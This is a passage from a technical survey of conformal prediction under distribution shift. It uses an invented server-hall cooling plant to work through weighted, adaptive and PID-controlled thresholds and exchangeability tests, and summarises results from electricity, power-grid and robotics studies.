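Gradual drift makes the conflict between recency and low error levels easier to see. Suppose the distribution of scores moves by up to ε per day, so that a day from j days ago is at a distance of at most εj from today. If the operators give equal weight to the last m days and ignore the rest, the bound for independent days becomes

loss ≤ εm, with a lowest usable error level of 1/(m + 1).

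With the minimum of 19 days for a 5% error level, the bound guarantees a loss below 5 percentage points only if the drift is slower than about 0.0026 per day. With the minimum of 99 days for a 1% level, guaranteeing a loss below 1 point requires a drift slower than about 0.0001 per day. Making both the error level and the allowed loss five times smaller therefore requires a plant that changes about 26 times more slowly. If the plant changes quickly, the operators have to choose between using only recent data and having a guarantee about rare events.

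*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) derives the best window length when the drift is smooth. A longer window includes more outdated cases, but a shorter one makes the threshold noisier. If the distribution changes at a bounded rate, the best length grows roughly as the number of observations to the power of two thirds. With eight times as many observations of the same gradual change, the best window would be about four times as long.

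This problem is worst for flags calibrated on failures. With 19 recorded failures and a 5% target, the new case has exactly 5% of the total weight when all cases count equally. Giving older failures any less weight raises that share above 5%, and the flag must stay up permanently. With 39 failures, which the invented plant would need 21 years to record, the operators can give each failure about 4% less weight than the next. The oldest failure would still have a fifth of a new one's weight, even though the plant would probably have replaced most of its equipment by then.

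### Measured losses in Australian electricity data

Barber and colleagues also measured coverage loss on real data. They used half-hourly electricity prices and demand in New South Wales and Victoria from 1996 to 1999 to predict how much electricity the two states transferred between them. To remove the daily cycle, they kept only the 3,444 observations from 9 a.m. to noon. They compared ordinary conformal prediction, a version that discounted each past observation by 0.99, and a version that also gave recent data more weight when fitting the forecasting model, all with a coverage target of 90%.

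As a control, they randomly shuffled the same data, which makes it exchangeable. They also ran the three methods on simulated data, some with no change, some with two abrupt changes and some with steady drift.

| Data | Equal weights | Discounted | Discounted, with recent data weighted in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, original order | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
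| Simulated, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulated, two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |

Ordinary conformal prediction lost almost five percentage points of coverage on average on the electricity data, and the control shows that the order of the data caused the loss. Coverage was well below target for a long stretch in the middle of the period because the transfers had become harder to predict, and it recovered once they became more regular.

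Discounting alone made the prediction intervals about 7% wider on average. Updating the model as well made them about 7% narrower than those of the ordinary method, with better coverage. For the invented plant, this suggests the operators should update the temperature forecaster as well as the threshold. A better forecaster produces smaller errors on ordinary days, so the threshold can be lower.

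These experiments used a 10% error level, and a discount of 0.99 gives the new case about 1% of the total weight. For a flag with a 1% target, that weight would have used up nearly all of the allowed error.

### Reweighting when only the conditions have changed

Discounting gives little protection just after a sudden change, and no method can fix this without making assumptions. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves that a bounded prediction set can't guarantee its coverage at a given moment if the distribution may shift in an unknown way. The operator has to set today's threshold before seeing today's score, and for any finite threshold, some shift would push the score above it almost every time. Only an infinite threshold guarantees coverage under every shift, and it would never flag a failure.

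One possible assumption is that the mix of conditions has changed but the scores still behave the same way in any given condition. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Hot days may be more common in summer, for example, while a hot day in July produces the same forecast errors as a hot day in April. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show that conformal prediction then keeps its full guarantee if each calibration case has the weight

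w(x) = (probability of condition x now) / (probability of condition x in the calibration period).

This is the likelihood ratio, which is a ratio of densities for conditions that vary continuously, such as temperature. As with discounting, the new case's score counts as infinite, but its weight now depends on its own conditions.

Suppose one day in ten was hot during the plant's calibration period, and four in ten will be hot this summer. Hot days then have weight 0.4/0.1 = 4, and other days have weight 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If 20 of the 199 calibration days were hot, a new hot day has a share of 2%, so no error level below 2% is usable on such a day. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, is

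effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

This comes to about 99 here. Reweighting has roughly the same effect on the threshold's precision as throwing away half the data.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aerofoils. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data so that some conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits, 90% intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Reweighting with the true likelihood ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller.

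They knew the true ratio because they had created the shift themselves. Fang points out that this ratio is rarely known in practice, and that errors in estimating it invalidate the finite-sample guarantee. A plant operator could estimate the share of hot days fairly well from weather records. But the score also depends on server load, humidity, recent maintenance and much else, and a ratio that covers all of these is much harder to estimate. Barber and colleagues note that a threshold weighted by a wrong ratio loses the guarantee even when the data are exchangeable, whereas fixed discounts preserve it.

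Reweighting cannot correct for some changes. If the calibration period had no hot days, there are no hot-day errors to weight more heavily. Reweighting also assumes that the distribution of forecast errors on hot days stays the same, and new cooling units may change it.

### Looking up similar days

An operator who can't write down a likelihood ratio may still recognise similar conditions. On a hot day with heavy server load, the operator could set the threshold using only past hot, busy days. This suits conditions that recur, because a useful case may be a year old, and a daily discount would have reduced its weight to almost nothing by then.

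RareCP automates the lookup for time series forecasts. It stores the recent history that preceded each past forecast, along with that forecast's error. For a new forecast, several small models each retrieve the past cases with the most similar histories, and another model sets how much weight each small model gets. RareCP then takes weighted quantiles of the retrieved errors. The similarity measure depends on the current situation, so it can change as the process drifts.

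Retrieving too few cases makes the quantile noisy, but increasing their number, K, means including days that are less alike. Heurich and colleagues prove that both errors shrink as the record grows, provided that K also grows but its share of the record shrinks toward zero, conditions vary smoothly and dependence over time is weak enough. The result applies in the limit of a very large dataset, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular record. At the invented plant, 20 retrieved days with equal weights couldn't support an error level below 1/21, or 4.8%, even if all were perfect matches.

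In tests on up to 22 forecasting datasets, RareCP produced more efficient intervals than other recent conformal methods while keeping measured coverage. The tests depart from the theory because the similarity measure was trained on the same errors later used to set the intervals. Heurich and colleagues chose this approach because splitting small datasets would leave too little data for training. They also adjusted the error level as new outcomes arrived, so the measured coverage isn't due to retrieval alone.

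### Widening the threshold for a shift of limited size

Operators who can't predict how conditions will change may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the change. They can then set a threshold that works for every distribution within that limit. For example, if the new distribution is within total variation distance ε of the calibration distribution, the probability of exceeding any threshold can rise by at most ε, so calibrating at an error level of α − ε keeps the actual error rate at or below α.

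At the invented plant, a 5% error limit with an allowance of 0.03 for shift means calibrating at 2%, which moves the threshold from the 190th smallest score to the 196th. An allowance of 0.05 or more uses up the whole error level and leaves no finite threshold. The shift of 0.15 in the worked example is three times 0.05, so no finite threshold can allow for it.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops this approach for a broad family of measures called f-divergences, which includes total variation distance. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio between the new and old probability densities, with f(1) = 0 so that identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The method depends on estimating how large future shifts will be. An operator could estimate this from how far the scores have moved between past seasons, but the estimate won't cover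 a kind of change that has never happened.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the idea to machines designed in a simulator and then used in the real world. Their monitor predicts whether a system, such as a swarm of drones, will meet its requirements, and widens its margin of error to allow for the difference between simulator and reality. They acknowledge that the size of this difference is often not known exactly beforehand, and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. In an experiment in an earlier version of this work, *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), only the widened margin reached its 80% coverage target when conditions changed.

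#### A learned throttle controller under stress

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, put a conformal safety layer around a learned controller for a simulated F-16 fighter. The controller adjusts the throttle to hold a commanded airspeed. The basic requirement, written in signal temporal logic (a formal language for requirements that involve time), is to stay within 5% of the commanded speed for the last ten seconds of a one-minute flight.

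The safety layer uses a linear model to predict the next airspeed and puts an interval around the prediction based on the model's errors in normal flights. It then looks for a throttle setting that would meet the requirement even at the worst speed in the interval. If there is none, it picks the setting that comes closest.

In the hardest test, Beirami and Islam changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delays, and changed the commanded speed in mid-flight. They also tightened the requirement to 2% over the last five seconds. The learned controller alone met the requirement in 12 of 20 flights. A simple layer that limits how quickly the throttle can move raised this to 15 of 20, and the conformal layer raised it to 19 of 20.

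The improvement over the unprotected controller is unlikely to be due to chance, but the conformal layer's four-flight lead over the simple layer could be. If the two layers were equally good, the conformal one would lead by four or more flights about 9% of the time.

Beirami and Islam overstate the result when they take it as evidence of a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, because they neither measured nor bounded the loss of coverage. They calibrated the interval on normal flights only, with an error level of 30% per prediction. Their procedure makes widening the interval optional, and they give no limit on the size of the shift. They report how often flights met the requirement, which a cautious layer can improve even if its intervals are wrong, but not how often the intervals contained the true airspeed under stress.

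### Taking a fresh sample after the change

The largest measured drops in coverage among these studies come from power grids. Operators have to know whether the grid would survive an outage of any single line, a property engineers call N-1 security. Running a full power-flow calculation for every possible outage after each control action takes too long, so operators use a quick linear estimate of the danger and skip the full calculation for outages that look safe.

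Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, used historical cases to calibrate a threshold for skipping outages, so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. Manoharan then raised the load on three simulated networks. The limit held on one, but on the other two, 50 to 86% of the skipped outages would have overloaded a line.

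The loss of coverage came from the score. On the largest network (1,354 connection points), the linear estimate predicted no overload for 97% of the dangerous outages once the network was under stress. No threshold could then separate dangerous outages from safe ones, and a rule that updated the threshold from observed errors still left the rate at about 50%. Reweighting would have required an unknown likelihood ratio, and reweighting for covariate shift alone would not have been enough because the same score now corresponded to a higher risk.

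Manoharan recalibrates for every control decision. The method picks a random sample of the current outages, runs the full calculation on them, and sets the threshold from the results. Because the sample is random, it represents the current outages however much conditions have changed. With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the outages below the threshold are dangerous, even if the linear estimate is useless. A bad estimate only increases the number of outages that need the full calculation.

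Across the three networks, 0.3 to 1.2% of the outages that the method left unchecked would have caused an overload. The method avoided 29 to 75% of the full calculations. That share fell to 16% in a test where the controller, a conventional optimiser that minimised cost, had pushed one network into less secure states. Manoharan leaves tests with a learned controller to future work.

A fresh sample still has to be large enough. Even if none of the sampled outages is dangerous, certifying a 15% limit with 90% confidence takes at least 15 outages, and a 5% limit takes 45. Grid operators can collect these quickly because a full calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on a network with 300 connection points. The invented plant has no trusted solver to work out whether the hall is about to overheat, so it has to collect data day by day. After an abrupt change, it would need 19 new ordinary days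 to set a 5% limit on false alarms from fresh data alone, and a 5% limit on missed failures would again take more than ten years.

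## Thresholds that adapt from observed errors

Operators who can't tell what has changed can still track how often the flag goes up, raising the threshold a little if it goes up too often and lowering it if it goes up too rarely. Adaptive conformal inference turns this into a fixed rule whose long-run error rate reaches a chosen target however the data change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the rule for sequential forecasts.

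### The update rule

The rule changes the error level that goes into the conformal formula. Let α be the target and αₜ the level in use at step t. Let errₜ be 1 if the new score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. After each step,

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ (gamma) is a step size that the operator chooses in advance. An error lowers the level by γ(1 − α), which raises the threshold. A step without an error raises the level by the much smaller amount γα, which lowers the threshold slightly. If errors occur at exactly the target rate, the two kinds of movement cancel.

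Suppose the invented plant applies this to its daily flag, with the 199 ordinary days as calibration data, a 5% target and a step size of 0.02. Each flag then lowers the level by 0.019, and each day without a flag raises it by 0.001. Hot weather begins on day 2.

| Day | Error level | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 190th smallest score | No |
| 2 | 0.051 | 190th smallest score | Yes |
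| 3 | 0.032 | 194th smallest score | Yes |
| 4 | 0.013 | 198th smallest score | Yes |
| 5 | −0.006 | Infinite | Impossible |
| 16 | 0.005 | Largest score | Possible again |

With 199 calibration days, the threshold is infinite whenever the level is below 0.005, so three flags in a row have switched the alarm off for 11 days.

This version of the rule treats every flag as a false alarm. If the heat only made the forecasts less accurate, raising the threshold is the right response. If a sticking valve caused all three flags, the higher threshold suppresses warnings of a real fault. Only flags calibrated on ordinary days have this problem, because the rule makes them less cautious after an error. In forecasting, an error is an outcome outside the interval, and the rule responds more cautiously by widening the interval. A flag calibrated on failures also becomes more cautious, because its errors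 are missed failures and the rule responds by making it easier to trigger.

### Why the error rate reaches the target

When the level is below zero, the threshold is infinite, so no error can occur and the next update raises the level. When the level is above one, every score counts as an error, so the next update lowers it. Since each update is smaller than γ, the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

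Adding up T updates gives

final level = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors),

which rearranges to

error rate − α = (α₁ − final level)/(γT).

The limits on the final level then give the bound that Gibbs and Candès proved:

|error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

This argument uses no probability, so it holds for every sequence of scores, even one that an adversary picks after seeing each threshold. It also holds if the operators retrain the forecaster or replace the calibration data along the way.

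The adaptive rule's guarantee is weaker because it limits only the share of errors over many past cases, not the chance of an error on the next one. Fang proved that a useful guarantee for the next case requires assumptions, so a limit on the long-run error rate is about the best a method can offer without them.

### How long the long run is

The rule adapts faster when it updates more often. Suppose that every five minutes the hypothetical plant also forecasts its hottest cold-aisle temperature, adds a safety margin, and raises a flag if the total exceeds 25°C. An error is now a reading above that total, and the target error rate is 1%.

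If the rule starts at the target with a step size of 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound is

(0.99 + 0.005)/(0.005T) = 199/T.

For this bound to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target, T must be 19,900.

| Time between steps | Time for 19,900 steps |
|---|---|
| Five minutes | 69 days |
| One hour | 2.3 years |
| One day | 54 years |

The bound covers errors that are too rare as well as too frequent, and nearly all of the 199 comes from errors that are too rare. When errors are too frequent, the level can fall only from 0.01 to −0.005, so there can be at most 0.015/0.005 = 3 more errors than the target allows. With a 1% target, the error rate after 300 steps, or 25 hours, must therefore be between 0% and 2%, which is within one percentage point of the target.

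The 69 days still indicate how long the rule may take to shrink a margin that is far too wide. Suppose engineers install a better forecaster whose errors never exceed the median of the old calibration scores. The level rises by only 0.00005 per quiet step, so it takes 9,800 steps, or 34 days, to climb from 1% to 50%. Until then the flag goes up more often than necessary, unless the operators also replace the calibration scores. Gibbs and Candès argue that no general bound could be much tighter just after the start, because the starting level may be badly wrong.

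A larger step size speeds this up. With a step size of 0.1, the bound is 10.9/T and the 69 days shrink to less than four. But one error then takes the level from 0.01 to −0.089, which makes the margin infinite for the next 89 steps, so the PID controllers run the hall for more than seven hours. The theory suggests a step size proportional to the square root of how much the ideal level changes from one step to the next, but operators don't know the size of that change in advance.

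### Errors that cluster and cancel out

The allowance of three extra errors applies to the total since the day the rule started, so a long period without errors allows many errors later. Thirty days without an error are 8,640 steps, which raise the level from 0.01 to 0.442 and make the margin very thin. If the hall then suddenly becomes harder to predict, 90 readings in a row can exceed the forecast plus margin before the level drops below zero. These errors last seven and a half hours, but the error rate for the whole period is 90 in 8,730, or 1.03%.

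A rule can even meet the target without using the data. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024) describe a predictor that switches at random, in the right proportions, between an empty set and a set containing every possible outcome. The equivalent daily flag would go up every twentieth day and on no other day, so it would be as useless as a flag based on random numbers.

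Adaptive conformal inference can drift towards this behaviour. Osbert Bastani and colleagues criticise it because the level may swing from far too high to far too low, so that the average is right only because opposite mistakes cancel. Similarly, in forecasts of Amazon's share price with a step size of 0.1, coverage stayed very close to its 90% target, but the rule achieved this by frequently returning infinite intervals. An operator can detect the problem by counting errors each week and recording how often the threshold is infinite.

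### Tests after simulated and real changes

Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over rolling windows of 500 trading days, about two years. With a fixed error level, coverage strayed far from its 90% target on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range that independent errors at a 10% rate would produce. But windows this long could hide a cluster of errors, as could the rolling averages for demand in Victoria.

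In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) tested conformal intervals on a simulated series that changes abruptly. They calibrated 90% intervals on 300 points, raised the mean of the series by one standard deviation of the noise, and measured coverage over the next 300 points, averaging the results over 50 repetitions. They did not update the forecasting model, so only the conformal step could adjust to the change.

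| Method | Coverage after the change |
|---|---|
| Static split conformal prediction | About 84% |
| Equal weights on the last 50 calibration points | 81% |
| Exponential or linear weights that favour recent points | Close to 90% |
| Continually replacing old errors with new ones | Close to 90% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Close to 90% |

The success of some of these remedies is puzzling. The exponential and linear weights applied only to data from before the change, so they carried no information about it. Stocker and colleagues also report that the adaptive rule worked at all three step sizes they tried, the smallest being 0.001. At that step size, an error rate of 16% lowers the level from 10% to only about 8% in 300 steps, which seems too small a correction to restore coverage.

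In *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) forecast day-ahead prices for 2020 and 2021, with a separate model for each hour of the day. After September 2021, prices rose steeply and became much more volatile. Without a conformal step, two of the five types of forecasting model reached their target coverage before then, but none did afterwards.

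Split conformal prediction with a rolling calibration window missed the target in both periods. Dutot and colleagues then retrained the model just before each calibration day, so that the calibration errors came from models as up to date as the one making the forecast. This met the target before September and afterwards missed it by less than the rolling window alone had. AgACI, which runs the adaptive rule with several step sizes and combines the results, came closer still but fell short in the final months. Combining AgACI forecasts from several models worked best.

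From September to December, each hourly model made 122 forecasts, one a day, which gives a daily adaptive rule little time to correct itself. If a single adaptive rule had started September at its 10% target with a step size of 0.005, its error rate over those months could have reached 27% without violating the bound from the long-run argument.

### Faster updates without a fixed step size

Since the best step size depends on how fast conditions change, several later methods adjust it automatically. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) runs several copies of the rule with different step sizes and picks one at random at each step, favoring those that have done well recently. The earlier AgACI gives old and recent performance similar weight, so it can be slow to react to an abrupt change after a long calm period. Gibbs and Candès's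 method replaces the step size with two other settings, but they found that one choice of these worked across many environments. They also report evidence that the method's level doesn't swing between extremes in the way Bastani and colleagues feared.

The method of Podkopaev and colleagues has no step size. It treats the threshold as the stake of a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. An error increases the wealth by 1 − α times the stake, and a step without an error reduces it by α times the stake. The next threshold is a fraction of the wealth, and this fraction is roughly the amount by which the error rate so far exceeds α. A run of errors increases both the fraction and the wealth, so the threshold can grow quickly.

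In their experiments, this performed as well as, or nearly as well as, competing rules with carefully tuned step sizes. They also prove that the thresholds' total loss, a measure of how well they track the right quantile, can't be much worse than that of the best fixed threshold. This helps rule out useless predictors that alternate between extremes. The long-run guarantee requires the scores to have an upper limit, because an adversary could otherwise choose a score above every threshold. The operator doesn't need to know the limit.

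Adaptation can also be slow because, after a change, the calibration data still contain errors made by an outdated forecasting model. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, therefore recompute all the recent errors with the updated model whenever a new observation arrives. They tested this on simulated data in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly. With a 90% target and the same type of forecasting model, ordinary adaptive conformal inference covered 95.5% of outcomes, and the version with recomputed errors covered 90.5% with intervals 30% narrower.

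For a false alarm flag, intervals that are too wide mean the threshold is too high, so the flag misses faults. The invented plant might therefore gain a lot from recomputing its old errors. However, Jun and Ohn's method is fast only for models such as kernel ridge regression, where a formula gives the effect of leaving out one observation. An ordinary neural network would need retraining many times at every step.

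### PID control of the threshold

The adaptive rule is a simple feedback controller. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) extends it with proportional, integral and derivative components, the same three that the invented plant's fallback controllers use.

- The proportional part moves the threshold q directly, with qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α), where η (eta) is a step size in the units of the score. With η = 0.1°C and a 1% target, an error widens the invented plant's margin by 0.099°C and a quiet step narrows it by 0.001°C. The margin never becomes infinite. If the margin starts at zero and forecast errors never exceed 5°C, the error rate is within 51/T of the target.
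- The integral part adds a correction based on the total excess of errors so far. The correction becomes large enough to stop any excess from growing too far, so the long-run guarantee holds even for scores without an upper limit.
- The derivative part is a second model, called a scorecaster, that predicts how large the next score is likely to be. At the plant it could widen the margin before a busy afternoon instead of waiting for errors. If the scores follow no predictable pattern, it only adds noise.

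Anticipating errors helped in half-hourly forecasts of electricity demand in New South Wales. The forecaster was a neural network, and the scorecaster included the daily pattern of demand. Adaptive conformal inference and conformal PID control both achieved the intended 90% coverage. But adaptive conformal inference produced infinite intervals at least a tenth of the time, and its median interval was more than twice as wide as that of PID control. Angelopoulos and colleagues caution that gains this large are likely only when the original forecaster makes predictable mistakes.

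They also applied the method to official four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from late 2020 to late 2022. The official 80% intervals contained 82% of outcomes over the whole period but missed eight weeks out of ten during the winter wave of 2020–21. Conformal PID control missed three of those ten weeks. Its intervals covered 86% of outcomes overall and were 37% wider on average than the official ones.

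The scorecaster could make this correction because it learned from forecast errors in all 50 states, many of which had their winter waves at about the same time. A company with a hundred server halls could similarly use errors in one hall to adjust the margins in the others, but an operator with a single hall has only that hall's history.

### Adjusting the decision itself

A wider margin is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the feedback directly to the decision. A variable λ (lambda) sets how aggressive the decision is, a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 measures how badly it turned out, and ε is the average loss that the user accepts. The update is

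λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

At the hypothetical plant, λ could set how far the learned controller may slow the fans, from 0 (fans stay at full speed) to 1 (no restriction). The loss could be 1 whenever a reading exceeds 24°C. Each reading above 24°C would then lower λ, and every other reading would raise it slightly.

A forecaster can always avoid errors by making the interval infinite, but a plant may have no equally safe action. The theorem therefore assumes that some value λ_safe is "eventually safe". If λ stays at or below this value for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no more than ε, whatever else happens. After t steps, with t at least K,

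average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

K can be large because a hall cools slowly. If full fan speed takes half an hour to bring the temperature below 24°C, six readings may be too warm, and it takes 600 steps for six readings to make up only 1% of the total. With K = 600, λ₁ = 0.5, λ_safe = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 1% + 608/t, which allows 8% of readings to be too warm over the first 30 days. If a chiller fails and even full fan speed can't cool the hall, the assumption is false and the bound no longer applies.

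Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a recorded scene full of pedestrians. The conformal controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 metres or more. A competing planner used adaptive conformal inference to put prediction sets around people and then tried to avoid those sets.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision |
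|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 9 s | 4.1 m | 0.2 m | Yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, three settings | 25–27 s | 4.6–5.2 m | 0.1–0.8 m | Yes, in all three |
| Conformal controller, smallest step size | 20 s | 3.3 m | 0.6 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three larger step sizes | 16–17 s | 3.6–4.0 m | 1.1–1.3 m | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.3 m | No |

The conformal controller was clearly faster than the planner with prediction sets. Those sets sometimes grew so large that the robot stopped, and pedestrians then walked into it. But every planner in the table kept an average distance above 2 metres, including the one that ignored people, so the guarantee can't explain why some runs ended without a collision. The difference between step sizes suggests that reacting quickly enough mattered more, though the evidence comes from one scene.

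In another simulation, the method adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt to keep a robot's failed grasps at or below 5%. Across 1,000 runs, it stayed within this limit and handled about as many items as a controller given the right speed in advance. Failed grasps are well suited as feedback because they are frequent, inexpensive and immediately visible.

### Rare failures and late labels

Dutot and colleagues state explicitly that online methods assume the true outcome becomes known before the next prediction. Infrastructure failures usually don't meet this condition. At the hypothetical plant, the next temperature is known within five minutes, but the next failure may not occur for 200 days.

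Suppose the operators calibrate the daily flag on 39 recorded failures and aim to miss at most 5% of failures. The rule now adjusts the level once per failure, according to whether the flag missed it. With a step size of 0.005, the number of misses can exceed 5% of the failures by up to 11, so guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% takes 220 failures, or about 120 years. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 40 failures, or 22 years. But a single miss then cuts the level from 5% to 0.25%, and 39 failures are too few to set a threshold for any level below 2.5%. The flag must then be raised every day until it has caught nine more failures of the learned controller, which can't happen while the PID controllers run the hall.

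If each outcome becomes known d steps late, up to d more errors can occur before the corrections take effect. In the five-minute example, the number of errors could then exceed the target share by 3 + d instead of 3. If the sensor readings reached the software a full day (288 steps) late, the excess could be 291. If technicians needed a week to decide whether each daily flag was a false alarm, a seven-day heat wave would be over before the threshold first responded to it.

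The COVID-19 forecasts had this problem too, since each outcome arrived four weeks after its forecast. This delay may be one reason a model that predicted errors was so useful there.

Every temperature reading updates the five-minute margin, so feedback is neither rare nor late. Any overheating without a flag also counts as an error, since the reading must have exceeded the forecast plus the margin. The 1% target therefore limits missed failures, but very loosely. The plant takes 57,600 readings in the 200 days it takes to produce one failure, so the target allows 576 errors in that time. To guarantee a 5% miss rate this way, the operators would need a target of one error in 1.15 million readings, or one every 11 years.

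## Testing whether the calibration data still apply

Operators can learn that a plant has changed without waiting for failures, because ordinary days also produce scores. If forecast errors at the invented cooling plant creep upwards for two months, the sequence of errors can be very unlikely under exchangeability even though no single day looks alarming. Conformal prediction can test for this. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package with ready-made tests, and distinguishes testing whether one observation looks unusual from testing whether the whole stream is still exchangeable.

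### Betting against exchangeability

The test uses a slightly different conformal p-value from the one that compares each day with the same 199 calibration days. Operators now compare each new day with every day so far, then keep it in the pool. On day t,

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / t,

where the t scores include today's own and u is a new random number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, today's is equally likely to hold any of the t ranks, and u spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width 1/t. The p-value is therefore uniform, meaning that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

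The p-values are also independent, even though they reuse the same data. Day 200's p-value depends only on how that day's score ranks among the first 200 scores, and day 199's depends only on how its score ranks among the first 199. Under exchangeability, the rank of day 200's score reveals nothing about the order of the earlier scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this independence fails if every new day is compared with one fixed calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, all later scores will tend to look high.

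A gambler with a starting capital of 1 can now bet that the p-values are not uniform. Before each day, the gambler chooses a nonnegative function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The day's p-value, p, multiplies the capital by f(p). For example, f(p) = 1.5 − p is a bet on small p-values, which come from high scores. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, and one of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If the p-values are uniform and independent, the expected capital tomorrow equals the capital today, whatever the gambler bets. Statisticians call a process with this property a martingale, and they call this one a conformal test martingale.

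Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose many gamblers play and each stops on reaching 100. The game is fair, so their average capital stays at 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, their money alone would push the average above 1. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, even if the test runs for decades. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would give three or four false alarms a year. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces this inequality with an exact equation, which allows lower alarm thresholds for a conformal test of this kind.

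### How long detection takes

If the natural logarithm of the capital grows by 0.1 per case after a change, the capital grows from 1 to 100 in ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 cases. The elapsed time depends on what counts as a case.

| One case | Time for 46 cases |
|---|---|
| A five-minute reading | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| A day | 6.5 weeks |
| A failure, at one every 200 days | 25 years |

If a power supply burns out and the hall overheats ten minutes later, even the five-minute test is far too slow. These tests suit changes that develop over weeks or months, such as clogging filters, and can't replace the flag.

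A growth rate of 0.1 corresponds to a modest change. With the bet 1.5 − p, it arises if new scores never fall in the lowest quarter of the old ones but are spread evenly over the rest. That would raise the plant's false alarm rate only from 5% to 6.7%. However large the change, the alarm takes at least 12 days, because this bet can multiply the capital by at most 1.5 per day. A bet that increases the capital more for very small p-values, such as 0.5/√p, could raise the alarm after about three days of record scores, but its capital shrinks about four times as fast in quiet periods.

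This shrinkage matters because most changes happen after the first day. A gambler who always bets 1.5 − p loses an average of 0.045 in log capital per quiet day. After a quiet year, the capital has fallen to about one fifteen-millionth, and the 46-day delay becomes 211 days. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a more careful strategy that divides the capital between betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting, and reallocates 1% of it at each step. This strategy loses only about 0.004 in log capital per case, but over a million simulated cases without a change, the typical capital still fell to 10 to the power of −1720.

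They therefore add two standard procedures that measure growth from earlier points instead of from the start. CUSUM raises an alarm when the capital reaches c times any earlier value, and Shiryaev–Roberts does so when the sum of its ratios to all earlier values reaches c. Both recover quickly from a long quiet period, but they offer a weaker guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is at least c cases, but a false alarm may be certain eventually.

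Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing the initial capital among gamblers who start on different days and lose nothing before they start. In simulations with an abrupt change, an earlier test's median delay grew from 24 cases to 216 when 4,000 cases came before the change. After a wait that long, the new test was two to four times faster than the earlier one across the simulated settings. Its delay still grows with the logarithm of the number of cases before the change, and Liu and colleagues prove that no test with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this.

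Detection is also delayed because new cases join the pool. After a month of high scores, high scores look normal and the capital stops growing, as happened in some of Vovk and colleagues' experiments. Comparing every case with a fixed reference set prevents this, but makes the p-values dependent. Liu and colleagues allow for that with a penalty on each bet, while Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact distribution of each rank given the ranks before it. Kuang and Xia also prove that the size of the calibration set limits how reliably any distribution-free test can detect a change, so running the test for longer can't fully make up for having few calibration days.

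### Choosing a score that reveals the change

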